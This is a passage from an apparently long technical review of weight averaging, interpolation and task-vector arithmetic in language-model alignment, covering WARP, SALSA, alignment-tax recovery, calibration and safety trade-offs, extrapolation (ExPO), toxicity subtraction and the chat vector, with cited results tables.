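Ramé and colleagues suggest a second benefit: the penalty pulls the policy toward the average, which may be a better model than the current policy. They tested this on the runs with a fixed reference by averaging each policy's weights without using the average in training. At a given KL, the averaged weights earned at least as much reward as the policy itself.

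The moving reference adds little overhead, since ordinary RLHF already keeps a reference model in memory. *EMAgnet* (2026) applies the same idea to games in which a policy learns by playing against itself, and cites earlier work in which a moving reference improved performance and stability in RLHF and other kinds of reinforcement learning.

### Why spherical interpolation goes further than a plain average

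As with WARM, checkpoints from a single run are too similar, so the second stage merges policies from independent runs, each with its own moving reference. The runs use the same starting model and reward, and differ only in prompt order.

The merging formula is spherical linear interpolation (SLERP), which computer animators used for rotations long before anyone applied it to language models. For two task vectors τ₁ and τ₂ with an angle Ω between them, it gives

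θ = θ_start + [sin((1 − λ)Ω) / sin Ω] · τ₁ + [sin(λΩ) / sin Ω] · τ₂.

Ramé and colleagues applied the formula separately to each of Gemma's 28 layers, because the angle can differ from layer to layer.

A small example shows how SLERP differs from a plain average. Suppose the starting model is at the origin and the two task vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are orthogonal and have length 1. Their plain average is (0.5, 0.5), with length √0.5 ≈ 0.71. For an even merge, SLERP multiplies each vector by sin 45° / sin 90° ≈ 0.71 instead of 0.5, which gives (0.71, 0.71), with length 1. The plain average is therefore 29% closer to the starting model than either policy is, while the SLERP merge is as far from it as they are.

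The task vectors of the toy network from the first section, (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, −0.8), are also orthogonal and equally long. Their plain merge has weights (1.5, 1.7), and SLERP moves further in the same direction, to (1.71, 1.58).

The even average of two vectors of equal length, separated by an angle Ω, keeps a fraction cos(Ω/2) of that length, which is 94% at 40° and 77% at 80°. Earlier work on supervised fine-tuning had found angles roughly between those two values. In the reinforcement learning runs on Gemma, the task vectors were close to 90° apart and nearly equal in length, so a plain average keeps about 71% of the length. Ramé and colleagues suspect that the angles were wider because each policy learned from its own generated responses, whereas supervised copies are all trained on the same answers. The full weights of the two policies were almost parallel because fine-tuning changes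 them so little. Applying SLERP to the full weights instead of the task vectors therefore gave about the same results as a plain average.

In experiments by Ramé and colleagues, merging two policies with SLERP gave a higher reward than either policy alone, and an equal merge gave the highest. The KL divergence from the starting model rose slightly. A plain average raised the reward less but clearly lowered the KL, because it lies closer to the starting model. They also show that when outputs change linearly with the weights, the KL of a plain average is at most the weighted average of the individual policies' KLs.

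When two task vectors are orthogonal and equally long, an even SLERP merge equals their plain average multiplied by 1.41. The two merges lie in the same direction from the SFT model and differ only in distance, so a developer could get the SLERP model by averaging normally and then extrapolating. Ramé and colleagues tested this by extending both kinds of merge to as much as twice their normal distance from the SFT model. The two performed similarly at low KL, and SLERP did better at high KL. Because the directions would be the same in the ideal case, any real gap must come from layers where the task vectors aren't orthogonal or equally long, or from noise.

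SLERP is also not strictly weight interpolation, because its coefficients for the two policies sum to 1.41 instead of 1. The merged weights therefore lie off the line between the policies, where linear mode connectivity does not guarantee good performance. Rewards were still high in these runs.

A merge can beat both of the policies it combines, even though each is just as far from the starting model. One possible explanation, which Ramé and colleagues did not test, is that the task vectors share a small useful part and differ mostly in noise. Suppose each vector has length 1, with a shared component of 0.2 and a separate component of 0.98 that is orthogonal to the other policy's. The angle between the vectors is then 88°, so they look almost unrelated. Averaging leaves the shared component at 0.2 but cuts the separate part to 0.69. SLERP then scales the average by 1.39, back to length 1,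 which gives a shared component of 0.28 and a separate part of 0.96. The merge has moved 39% further in the shared direction than either policy, for the same total distance. If that direction raises the reward, the merge should beat both policies.

The same reasoning predicts that merging more policies should help, and it did, up to the five that Ramé and colleagues tried. With SLERP, adding policies mainly raised the reward. With plain averaging, adding them mainly lowered the KL, as expected, since the average of five orthogonal vectors of length 1 has a length of only 0.45. SLERP is defined for two vectors, so they merged larger groups one policy at a time, which weights the policies slightly unequally. For three orthogonal vectors, the coefficients are 0.61, 0.61 and 0.50. Ramé and colleagues describe the procedure as certainly suboptimal, but repeating the experiment five times gave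 only small differences.

### Moving back and starting again

The third stage interpolates between the starting model and the merged policy:

θ = (1 − λ)θ_start + λθ_merged,

where λ is now the merged policy's share. Lowering λ reduced the KL almost in proportion, but the reward fell more slowly. The models along this line therefore had more reward at a given KL than the checkpoints that the training runs had passed through. Longer training helped even for developers who want little drift, because a longer run followed by a smaller λ beat a shorter run.

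Ramé and colleagues normally started the next round from the model at λ = 0.3. In the example with two orthogonal vectors, this model is at (0.21, 0.21), well inside the triangle formed by the starting model and the two policies. A plain average would reach the same point with λ = 0.42, so the choice between SLERP and plain averaging hardly affects the restart if the developer adjusts λ. The practical advantage of SLERP is that λ = 0.3 gives about the same drift however many policies are merged.

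The best restart point depends on how much training will follow. Starting the second round from λ = 0.5 instead gave better results at high KL but worse results below a KL of about 65. Ramé and colleagues compare λ to a learning rate, since smaller steps give better results but more of them are needed. Merging all four policies from the two versions of the second round worked better still, but took twice the compute.

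The experiment had five rounds, with two policies in each. The runs lasted 9,000 steps in the first round, 7,000 in the next two and 5,000 in the last two. Each round improved the trade-off between reward and KL, but by less than the round before.

### How much of the improvement comes from merging

The reward figures alone can't settle whether WARP makes better models. Ramé and colleagues used the largest reward model available to them, which left no stronger one to act as an independent check, and they acknowledge that its scores are reliable only near the SFT model. They therefore also compared responses with those of three models from the French company Mistral. In each comparison, "much better" counted as 1.5 points, "better" as 1, "slightly better" as 0.5 and a tie as 0, with negative scores for losses. The table shows the averages:

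| Gemma 7B policy | Against Mistral 7B v1 | Against Mistral 7B v2 | Against Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's release 1.0 | 0.24 | −0.01 | −0.08 |
| Google's release 1.1 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Single policy with moving reference | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| WARP, round 1 | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| WARP, round 2 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| WARP, round 3 | 0.45 | **0.26** | **0.18** |
| WARP, round 4 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
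| WARP, round 5 | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.17 |

The single policy is the most useful baseline because it was trained with the first stage of WARP but not merged. It did about as well as Google's release 1.1. One round of merging added between 0.05 and 0.07 points, and three rounds added between 0.08 and 0.11. A gain of 0.11 is equivalent to changing 11 ties in every 100 comparisons to "better". More than half of the total gain came from the first round, and there was no further improvement after the third.

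The merged policies also had more training. A single run took 9,000 steps, while the first round took 18,000, three rounds took 46,000, and all five took 66,000. The preference table doesn't include an unmerged policy trained for as many steps. Two other tests suggest that independent runs matter. Moving a single policy back toward the SFT model gave a much smaller gain in reward than merging two policies first. Averaging four checkpoints from steps 6,000 to 9,000 of one run before moving back did not help. These tests support merging as a way to improve the trade-off between reward and KL, but they didn't measure preference, so they don't show how much of the preference gain came from merging.

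Ramé and colleagues see the extra training as a way to turn more compute into better alignment, much as developers already do in pre-training. The runs within a round can proceed in parallel, but the rounds must run in sequence.

Results on standard tests look more impressive but have a weaker baseline:

| Test | Gemma 7B, release 1.1 | WARP, round 3 |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 55.6 | 66.8 |
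| MATH (competition mathematics) | 25.6 | 31.0 |
| MBPP (programming) | 39.0 | 45.4 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 46.9 | 50.0 |
| Big Bench Hard (varied difficult tasks) | 53.1 | 58.8 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 56.4 | 57.6 |

This comparison is with Google's release, which was trained differently, and not with the single policy. The 11-point gain on GSM8K therefore combines the effect of merging with everything else that differed between the two models. Still, the scores make it unlikely that WARP's higher reward came with a broad loss of ability.

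Longer responses may explain part of the preference gain, since the third round's policies produced longer responses than the first round's at the same KL. In a separate run, a length penalty fixed this. Merging the policy trained with the penalty and one trained without it also reduced length, and gave a better trade-off between reward and KL than merging two policies with identical training. Merging may therefore work better when the policies have slightly different objectives, as long as they remain close enough to merge.

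### Averaging SFT models to get a better reference

Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2024), in *SALSA*, averaged models before reinforcement learning instead of during or after it. They fine-tuned two SFT models on the same data with different random seeds, and used the even average of their weights as a fixed KL reference. The policy itself still started from one of the two SFT models. The only change to the training objective was the replacement of π_ref by the averaged model:

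E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_average).

The averaged model serves as the reference because it already earned higher reward than the individual SFT models. Before any reinforcement learning, mean reward along the line between two SFT models peaked at the midpoint. With three SFT models, it was highest near the center of the triangle they formed. A policy that must stay near its reference should benefit from a reference with higher reward.

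Chegini and colleagues compared SALSA with ordinary PPO on Llama-2 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2B, and used GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. Counting each tie as half a win, SALSA won between 50.7% and 57.2% of comparisons across the three models and three sets of prompts. The raw counts for Llama-2 7B show that most comparisons were ties:

| Prompts | SALSA wins | PPO wins | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 29 | 21 | 110 |
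| Arena-Hard | 102 | 62 | 335 |
| UltraFeedback | 477 | 447 | 1,075 |

Only the Arena-Hard result is too large to be explained by chance in the choice of prompts. PPO was also a weak baseline, since for this model it barely beat the SFT model it started from.

Chegini and colleagues also used different penalties for the two methods, choosing the β with the highest win rate for each, which was 0.2 for PPO and 0.01 for SALSA. PPO produced gibberish at β = 0.01, so the averaged reference did allow a much weaker penalty. But SALSA could not use a strong penalty, because its responses then became nearly empty. An empty response has a KL of zero, whatever the reference. The policy may be more likely to exploit this under SALSA because it doesn't start at its reference, so it incurs a penalty from the first step and can reduce it immediately by writing less. In ordinary PPO, the initial penalty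 is zero.

Two further tests with Mistral 7B suggest that averaging the weights produced the gain. A policy trained with the second SFT model alone as the reference won only 43.07% of Arena-Hard comparisons with PPO. A policy trained with both SFT models as separate references, with their two KL penalties averaged, did no better than PPO. In a test with Llama-2 7B, a reference averaged from three SFT models had a higher win rate than one averaged from two.

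SALSA requires one extra SFT run to produce the second model, which takes far less compute than WARP's extra reinforcement learning. But its measured gains are small, and its fixed reference model has to suit the whole reinforcement learning run.

### Averaging in released models

In 2026, Song and Zheng described merging as a mainstream part of language model development. Developers have reported using averaging in some well-known models, but they disclose little about what it contributed.

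*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta averaged models from experiments with different versions of the data or different training settings. Meta did this for reward models, SFT models and models trained by direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model. This is close to the original model soups, in which all the averaged models are trained for the same goal. The paper describes the averaging in a single sentence and gives neither the merging coefficients nor a comparison with unmerged models.

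Google DeepMind later based the reinforcement learning stage of Gemma 3's training on improved versions of WARM, WARP and BOND, a method that trains a policy to imitate best-of-N sampling (*Gemma 3 Technical Report*, 2025). The averaged reward models were trained on human feedback, and other rewards came from running code and checking answers to mathematics problems. The report doesn't describe the improvements to WARM or WARP.

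Gemma 3's results can't show how much averaging helped. The 27-billion-parameter version scored 1338 in preliminary results from Chatbot Arena, where people compare anonymous models, while Gemma 2's version of the same size scored 1220. But Google had also changed the architecture, the pre-training data, the distillation method and the rewards. Google's experiments that varied one component at a time focused mainly on architecture and vision.

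The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes post-training as similar to Gemma 3's, with an added mode in which the model reasons before it answers. Its section on instruction tuning doesn't mention WARM or WARP. Gemma 4's post-training may well still use averaging, but the report doesn't establish that it does.

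## What is gained and lost by moving a model back toward its starting point?

WARP's last stage, which moves a merged policy part of the way back toward the SFT model, also works as a method on its own. It needs only the weights of one model before and after some stage of training:

θ = (1 − λ)θ_before + λθ_after = θ_before + λτ,

where τ is the task vector for that stage. Values of λ between 0 and 1 keep part of the change, and values above 1 exaggerate it. The effect depends on which stage τ covers. Moving back toward the SFT model undoes only preference training, while moving back toward the pre-trained model also undoes the training that taught the model to follow instructions.

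### Recovering abilities lost in alignment training

The usual reason for moving back is the alignment tax, the loss of other abilities caused by alignment training. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) measured this loss in OpenLLaMA-3B, which has 3 billion weights. They first fine-tuned the model on chat conversations, then trained it for helpfulness and harmlessness in ten rounds. In each round, the model wrote 32 responses to each of 2,048 prompts, and they fine-tuned it on the highest-reward response to each prompt. As the reward rose, reading comprehension and French-to-English translation got steadily worse, while scores on common-sense questions rose and then fell.

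"Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF" compared averaging the SFT and RLHF weights with early stopping, LoRA, keeping a moving average of the weights during training, and penalizing changes in the model's weights or outputs. Every method gave up some reward to preserve other abilities, but averaging the SFT and RLHF weights had a better trade-off than nearly all the others. It also beat a KL penalty in a separate test with PPO.

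Replaying pre-training text during alignment training was the strongest alternative to averaging. It did better than averaging on reading comprehension but worse on common sense and translation, even with four times as much replayed text as alignment data. Lin and colleagues suggest that the replayed text was too small a sample of the 1.2 trillion pre-training tokens to cover every ability.

One paper recommends a coefficient of 0.2 for interpolating between the SFT and RLHF models, and reports that this value reduced the alignment tax without hurting alignment. In the paper's formula, 0.2 is the RLHF model's share, so this would mean undoing 80% of the change made by RLHF without lowering reward. That is hard to reconcile with the paper's own trade-off curves, and 0.2 may really be the SFT model's share. It is therefore safer for developers to test several values than to copy this one.

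### Why layers may need different coefficients

Lin and colleagues explain the success of averaging with a simplified model of classification. Two classifiers each use n features, of which n_o are the same, and any feature can be misleading. If both classifiers do the same task, their average is as accurate as a single classifier with

2n² / (n + n_o)

features. With ten features each, the average performs like a classifier with 20 features if none are shared, 13.3 if five are shared and 10 if all are shared. If the two tasks have no categories in common, one classifier's features are no use for the other's task, and averaging changes neither accuracy. Averaging therefore helps most when the tasks are similar but the models have learned different features for them.

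Chatting and translating both depend on good representations of words in a network's early layers, though they may look different in the later ones. Lin and colleagues therefore expected averaging to help most in the early layers. They divided the network's 26 layers into three parts and averaged one part at a time, keeping the RLHF weights in the other two. Averaging the first eight layers improved both the reward and the other abilities, and the result also held for models trained with PPO and DPO.

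This supports the prediction about early layers, but the simplified model leaves out conflict between the tasks. Because averaging can never reduce accuracy in this model, the model can't explain why most merges in the experiments lost some reward.

The improved method, heterogeneous model averaging, gives each of the three parts of the model its own coefficient. A developer who wants an average coefficient of 0.4 might end up with 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. To find the coefficients, the method collects about 2,000 high-reward responses from the RLHF model and chooses the values that make those responses most probable, so it needs no data on the abilities it is meant to preserve.

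Dividing the network into three parts, each with its own coefficient, gave a better trade-off than a single coefficient for all three training algorithms. Six or nine parts worked less well than three because the extra coefficients raised the reward but lowered reading comprehension. On two models with about 7 billion weights each, the method raised the win rate against GPT-4 from 8.1% to 9.3% in one and from 11.3% to 11.5% in the other. Reading comprehension rose by 1.5 and 1.3 points, respectively. These gains are small, but every measured ability improved in both models.

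### Accuracy and calibration

Alignment training can also make a model overconfident. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so answers it gives with 70% confidence should be right about 70% of the time. Expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. A model that is 90% confident in every answer but right only 40% of the time has an error of 0.5.

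*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2025) compares pre-trained models with their released instruct versions, so its task vectors cover all of post-training. In all seven Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5 models tested on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam, the instruct version was much worse calibrated, while accuracy rose or fell by at most 3 points. On another test, average confidence rose from about 40% to over 90%.

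They then merged each pair at nine values of λ. They mainly used SLERP, though plain averaging gave similar results. These are the scores for the Gemma 3 model with 12 billion weights:

| λ | MMLU-Pro accuracy (%) | Calibration error on MMLU-Pro | Instruction following (%) | Competition mathematics (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (pre-trained) | 42.4 | **0.02** | 19.4 | 16.3 |
| 0.4 | **44.3** | 0.22 | 40.7 | 38.8 |
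| 0.5 | 44.1 | 0.27 | 47.5 | 43.0 |
| 0.7 | 43.2 | 0.35 | 55.5 | 48.5 |
| 0.9 | 41.4 | 0.43 | 76.2 | 55.1 |
| 1 (instruct) | 39.8 | 0.53 | **77.1** | **55.8** |

At λ = 0.4, the merged model was more accurate on MMLU-Pro than either model it came from. Hu and colleagues emphasize that such merges beat the instruct model on both accuracy and calibration. But the λ = 0.4 merge lost 36 points on instruction following and 17 on mathematics, so it would be a poor replacement for a chatbot. Their suggested default of λ = 0.5 has the same problem.

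For this model, λ = 0.9 looks like a better choice, since it improves accuracy and calibration and lowers each of the other two scores by less than a point. It isn't a good choice for every model, because the same value reduced instruction following from 71.4% to 56.8% in Qwen2.5 7B and from 73.0% to 39.2% in Llama 3.1 8B.

Some merged models are more accurate than both the starting model and the post-trained one. Hu and colleagues argue that post-training leaves the model in a narrow minimum of the loss, where it is overconfident, and that interpolation moves it toward a wider one, where models tend to generalize better. They acknowledge that they have no formal theory of why merging should improve accuracy over both models.

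Part of the pattern needs only a benefit that grows in proportion to λ and a harm that grows with its square. The parabola through the MMLU-Pro scores at λ = 0, 0.5 and 1 is

accuracy = 42.35 + 9.41λ − 11.94λ².

The parabola peaks at λ = 0.39 with an accuracy of 44.2%, almost exactly where the best merge was. A small step away from the pre-trained model brings most of the benefit and little of the harm. The parabola doesn't show what the benefit and harm are. One possibility is that the two models make different mistakes, and merging partly cancels them out, as an ensemble would.

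Calibration error rose with λ in this model, so calibration had no such peak. A developer who only wants better calibration could use temperature scaling, which divides a model's logits by a constant. This makes the model less confident without changing which answer it ranks first, so, unlike merging, it doesn't sacrifice instruction following. Hu and colleagues object that temperature scaling needs labeled examples for each task and can't improve accuracy. Merging can also make responses more varied. On a test of predicting how groups of people answer questions, the best merge scored 20.4, compared with 18.2 for the instruct model and 7.7 for the pre-trained one.

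### How quickly safety is lost

Hu and colleagues also ran two safety tests on merges of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B. ToxiGen concerns hateful statements about minority groups, and a higher score is safer. WMDP consists of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, such as how to make biological weapons, and a lower score is safer.

| λ | Gemma, ToxiGen | Gemma, WMDP | Qwen, ToxiGen | Qwen, WMDP |
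|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (pre-trained) | 43.2 | 56.2 | 60.3 | 60.8 |
| 0.5 | 43.3 | 58.8 | 58.5 | 62.1 |
| 0.7 | 54.6 | 58.5 | 58.3 | 62.5 |
| 0.9 | 58.2 | 58.3 | 58.1 | 62.1 |
| 1 (instruct) | 86.4 | 56.4 | 82.8 | 58.4 |

Hazardous knowledge stayed nearly flat, but ToxiGen scores fell sharply. Moving the models just a tenth of the way back erased 28 of the 43 points Gemma had gained from post-training, and all of Qwen's gain. The setting that had looked like a good trade-off for Gemma therefore had a large drawback, which a developer who tested only accuracy and instruction following would have missed.

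Hu and colleagues treat ToxiGen scores as a measure of toxic output, but the dataset was built for detecting hate speech. Gemma scored exactly 43.2 at λ = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, which could happen if the model gave the same answer to every question. Some of the drop may therefore come from the model losing its ability to classify statements. Neither test measures whether a model refuses dangerous requests.

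A merged model can score worse on safety benchmarks than its pre-trained model. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, all nine Qwen merges scored below the pre-trained model on ToxiGen, and all nine Gemma merges scored above it on hazardous knowledge. These results contradict their argument that any merge is inherently at least as safe as its pre-trained model, which is already public. The differences are only a few points and may not matter much, but interpolation does not guarantee that they will stay small.

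The argument also leaves out what a merged model can do. At λ = 0.5, Gemma had the same ToxiGen score as the pre-trained model, but it followed more than twice as many instructions and solved more than twice as many mathematics problems. If refusals faded as quickly as the ToxiGen score, such a model would be more useful than the pre-trained model to someone with harmful aims. Anyone could already make this merge, because both sets of weights are public. For a company deploying a chatbot, however, the relevant comparison is with the instruct model it would otherwise use. Hu and colleagues warn that any merge needs thorough safety testing before use.

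Moving back only as far as the SFT model may be less risky. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) measured how often versions of the 7-billion-weight OLMo 3 gave unsafe answers to harmful requests. On the SORRY-Bench prompts, the rate was 39.0% for the pre-trained model, 3.0% after SFT and 3.9% for the finished instruct model. On a second set of prompts, the rates were 35.4%, 4.8% and 9.8%. The SFT model was the safest of the three on both sets, so moving the instruct model toward it might improve safety. However, Latif and colleagues compared released checkpoints, not merges, and the ToxiGen results show that the safety of two models does not reliably predict the safety of merges between them.

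### Interpolating between instruct and reasoning models

Some developers release two versions of a model, an instruct version that answers quickly and a reasoning version that first writes out a long chain of thought. Neither is the other's starting point, but interpolation between them can control how much a model reasons. Yang, Si and colleagues (2026), in *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation*, tested this with two versions of Qwen3-4B on five sets of mathematics problems:

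| Model | Average accuracy (%) | Tokens used, relative to the reasoning model (%) | Responses with explicit reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct (λ = 0) | 78.4 | 37.5 | 0 |
| λ = 0.3 | 81.0 | 36 | 0 |
| λ = 0.5 | 85.3 | 53 | 64 |
| λ = 0.7 | **89.9** | 73 | 100 |
| Reasoning (λ = 1) | 88.2 | 100 | 100 |

At λ = 0.7, the merged model was slightly more accurate than the reasoning model and used about a quarter fewer tokens. Accuracy changed smoothly, but explicit reasoning went from absent to universal between λ = 0.3 and λ = 0.7. When a second pair of models was merged at λ = 0.7, the result used 31% fewer tokens than the reasoning model but was 1.1 points less accurate. On one set of difficult competition problems, that merge used 5% more tokens than the reasoning model and solved fewer problems.

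Yang and colleagues attribute the smooth results to linear mode connectivity, citing a cosine similarity above 0.99 between the two models' weights in every layer. That similarity is weak evidence because the full weights of related models are nearly parallel anyway, and the accuracy of the merged models is better evidence.

They also developed ways to choose a different λ for each question. One asks both models for an immediate answer and records their confidence, C₁ and C₂. It then calculates

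S = 1 − (C₁ + C₂)/2 + |C₁ − C₂|

and sets a higher λ when S is higher. If both models are 95% confident, S is 0.05, and the question gets little reasoning. If one is 40% confident and the other 80%, S is 0.8. This reached 90.7% accuracy with 60% of the tokens. A small model trained to choose λ reached 91.6% with 71%. The cost is that the developer must store several merges or average the weights again for each question.

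*ThinkSwitch* (2026) aims to teach a reasoning model a new task while keeping it close to the original. The reasoning model answers a set of questions, the instruct model learns from those answers with the reasoning removed, and SLERP then interpolates between the updated instruct model and the reasoning model.

Mathematics scores don't measure whether such merges are safe, and the reasoning version may be less safe than the instruct version. In Latif and colleagues' tests, the reasoning version of OLMo 3 gave unsafe final answers to 7.6% of SORRY-Bench prompts, compared with 3.9% for the instruct version. On the second set of prompts, the rates were 15.3% and 9.8%. The two versions had different training data, so reasoning may not be the cause. But turning on Qwen3's reasoning mode, which leaves the weights unchanged, also raised the unsafe rate at all four sizes tested, although the increase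 was not statistically significant for the largest. *ReasonAny* (2026) scores merges for safety, but it combines a reasoning model with a separate safety-tuned model, so its scores don't cover merges of instruct and reasoning versions.

### Going beyond the aligned model

If alignment training stops too early, the best model may lie past the end of the line. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment*, proposed a method called ExPO that continues in the same direction:

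θ_new = θ_aligned + α(θ_aligned − θ_SFT).

This is the earlier formula with λ = 1 + α. For small α, the change in alignment is roughly α times its slope at the aligned model in the direction of training. If alignment is still improving at that point, a small step further should improve it more. Zheng and colleagues expect this to be common because the KL penalty limits how far training moves the model.

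ExPO improved the AlpacaEval 2.0 results of all twelve open models it was applied to, which had between 1.8 billion and 70 billion weights. The value of α, between 0.1 and 0.5, was chosen with a separate reward model. In AlpacaEval 2.0, a GPT-4 model compares responses with those of GPT-4. The average gain in win rate was 4.4 points, but only 2.1 points after a correction for response length, so roughly half of the improvement came from longer responses. The largest corrected gain was 4.5 points, for a model with 70 billion weights.

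The gains were often larger for models with less preference training. Zheng and colleagues trained one SFT model on different shares of a preference dataset and measured the length-corrected win rate:

| Share of data | Before extrapolation (%) | After extrapolation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.1 | 14.7 |
| 10% | 10.4 | 16.3 |
| 20% | 12.9 | **21.3** |
| 40% | 14.6 | 16.6 |
| 100% | 17.3 | 20.2 |

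Extrapolation amplifies everything that training changed, including unwanted habits. Extrapolating from a model trained on a fifth of the data beat full training. With very little data, the direction of training was probably too inaccurate to extrapolate along. The model trained on 40% of the data had probably learned to favor length, since preferred responses in the dataset averaged 319 tokens and rejected ones 277. Even a very small α made this model's responses much longer. In general, the reward rose with α to a peak and then fell. The best rewards usually came with responses of 500 to 600 tokens, far longer than the preferred examples.

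The starting point matters even more for extrapolation than for interpolation. Extrapolating from a pre-trained model through its SFT version made performance worse, and extrapolating between two SFT models built on different pre-trained models could make the resulting model collapse. Hu and colleagues found a similar decline when they extrapolated from pre-trained Gemma 3 12B through its instruct version. Instruction following fell from 77.1% at λ = 1 to 75.4% at λ = 1.1, 58.8% at λ = 1.5 and 10.4% at λ = 2, where the model solved fewer than 1% of the mathematics problems. They concluded that extrapolation is not a viable way to improve a model. Zheng and colleagues' results suggest a narrower conclusion, that a short step can help when the line starts at the SFT model and covers only preference training.

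## Can alignment be transferred by adding one model's weight change to another?

Moving back and extrapolating both keep a model on the line through its own earlier weights. A developer can also add one model's task vector to a different model of the same shape. If the vector contains what alignment training taught the first model, the second might become aligned without its own alignment training.

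### Subtracting toxicity

Ilharco and colleagues tested subtracting a task vector, rather than adding one, to make GPT-2 Large less toxic. They computed the vector from a copy of the model fine-tuned on highly toxic online comments. Subtracting it cut the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8%. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 16.4 to 16.9, so the model stayed almost as fluent. Fine-tuning on non-toxic comments instead left 1.8% of outputs toxic.

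The reason to expect this is the same first-order approximation that explains averaging. If f(θ) is the amount of toxic text a model writes, then for a small step

f(θ₀ + ατ) ≈ f(θ₀) + α∇f · τ.

A positive α raises toxicity, so a negative α should lower it. But the model will keep its other abilities only if the vector has little effect on anything except toxicity. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, which studied models that handle both images and text, attributes the method's success to weight disentanglement, meaning that different directions in weight space control the model's behavior on separate kinds of input.

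Disentanglement is never complete. A copy trained on toxic comments learns insults, but it also adjusts general language skills that other kinds of training use, and subtraction removes those adjustments too. Damirchi, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing*, measured the damage in LLaMA-2 7B:

| Model | Toxicity, ToxiGen | Toxicity, RealToxicityPrompts | Average of four ability tests |
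|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.1 | 51.4 | 35.9 |
| Minus the whole toxic vector | 73.1 | 17.3 | 31.5 |
| Minus its unique part only | 32.1 | 5.9 | 34.2–34.7 |

Subtracting the whole toxic vector lowered a score for difficult reasoning tasks from 39.0 to 30.1, while the score for school mathematics stayed the same. To find the part unique to the toxic vector, Damirchi and colleagues compared it with task vectors from seven unrelated models, trained on material such as physics books and Roman novels. For each weight matrix, they looked for directions the vectors share. If P₁ and P₂ project onto the directions that two vectors use, the eigenvalues of P₁P₂ are the squared cosines of the angles between them, so 1 means a shared direction and 0 an unrelated one. They treated directions with eigenvalues above 0.85 as shared, which for two vectors means an angle below about 23°, and removed those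 directions before subtracting. Abilities declined more slowly when the comparison included more unrelated models.

### The chat vector

Ilharco and colleagues also found that task vectors can complete analogies of the form "A is to B as C is to D". Huang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Chat Vector*, applied this to language: pre-trained LLaMA 2 is to LLaMA 2 Chat as a Chinese LLaMA 2 is to a Chinese chatbot. The aim was to avoid repeating RLHF, which needs new human comparisons, in every language. Their method has three steps:

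1. Subtract the weights of LLaMA 2 from those of LLaMA 2 Chat. The difference, τ_chat, covers both SFT and RLHF.
2. Continue pre-training the original LLaMA 2 on text in the new language. For Traditional Chinese, they used 3.1 billion tokens.
3. Add τ_chat to the weights of the Chinese model.

The result is θ_pre + τ_Chinese + τ_chat, with both task vectors added in full. In some versions, Huang and colleagues also fine-tuned the Chinese model on about 80,000 prompts and answers before the third step.

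GPT-4 scored the answers to 80 translated questions out of 10. For safety, GPT-3.5 judged replies to 200 prompts in each of seven risky categories, and the table averages the seven rates:

| Traditional Chinese model, 13 billion weights | Answer score | Unsafe replies (%) | Replies to safety prompts in Chinese (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, no chat vector | 6.13 | 21.4 | 99.9 |
| Chat vector only | 7.03 | 6.1 | 62.6 |
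| Fine-tuned, then chat vector | **7.37** | **3.4** | **100** |
| LLaMA 2 Chat, trained further on the same Chinese data | 6.46 | 7.9 | 99.9 |

The last row shows the alternative of training the chat model on Chinese. This did worse than fine-tuning first and then adding the chat vector, probably because the Chinese training overwrote some of the chat behavior. One conversation illustrates this, though a single example can't show how common the problem is. A user asked the model to remember the phrase "lightning bolt". The retrained chat model failed to repeat it later, while the model with the chat vector succeeded. The Chinese fine-tuning data contained no multi-turn conversations, so this ability must have come from the vector.

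Toxicity showed a similar pattern. When Huang and colleagues added the chat vector to the Chinese model, its average toxicity score fell from 0.16 to 0.07 on Chinese translations of prompts that tend to provoke toxic text. Continuing pre-training from LLaMA 2 Chat gave a score of 0.11, or 0.08 with fine-tuning as well.

The main failure was replies in the wrong language. LLaMA 2 Chat tends to answer Chinese users in English, and the chat vector can carry that habit over. The problem was worse in a second Chinese model, where Huang and colleagues also tried adding half the vector:

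| Second Chinese model, 13 billion weights | Answer score | Unsafe replies (%) | Replies to safety prompts in Chinese (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full chat vector | 7.07 | 0.7 | 20.9 |
| Half chat vector | 4.61 | 16.2 | 99.9 |
| Fine-tuned, no chat vector | 7.58 | 1.7 | 100 |
| Fine-tuned, full chat vector | 7.86 | 0.6 | 48.1 |
| Fine-tuned, half chat vector | **7.89** | **0.4** | **100** |

Halving the vector solved the problem only for the fine-tuned model. Without fine-tuning, the full vector gave safe replies that were mostly not in Chinese, while the halved vector gave Chinese replies that were often unsafe. A low unsafe rate is therefore weak evidence of transfer unless someone also checks the language of the refusals. Huang and colleagues used no human judges, and they could not compare the method with RLHF in Chinese because the data behind LLaMA 2 Chat isn't public.

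The same arithmetic worked in Korean, where adding the chat vector gave an answer score of 6.08, compared with 4.15 for fine-tuning. Later work extended it to other abilities. For example, *Enhancing Japanese Large Language Models with Reasoning Vectors* (2025) transfers the weight change from reasoning training to Japanese models.

### Adding alignment to a medical or financial model

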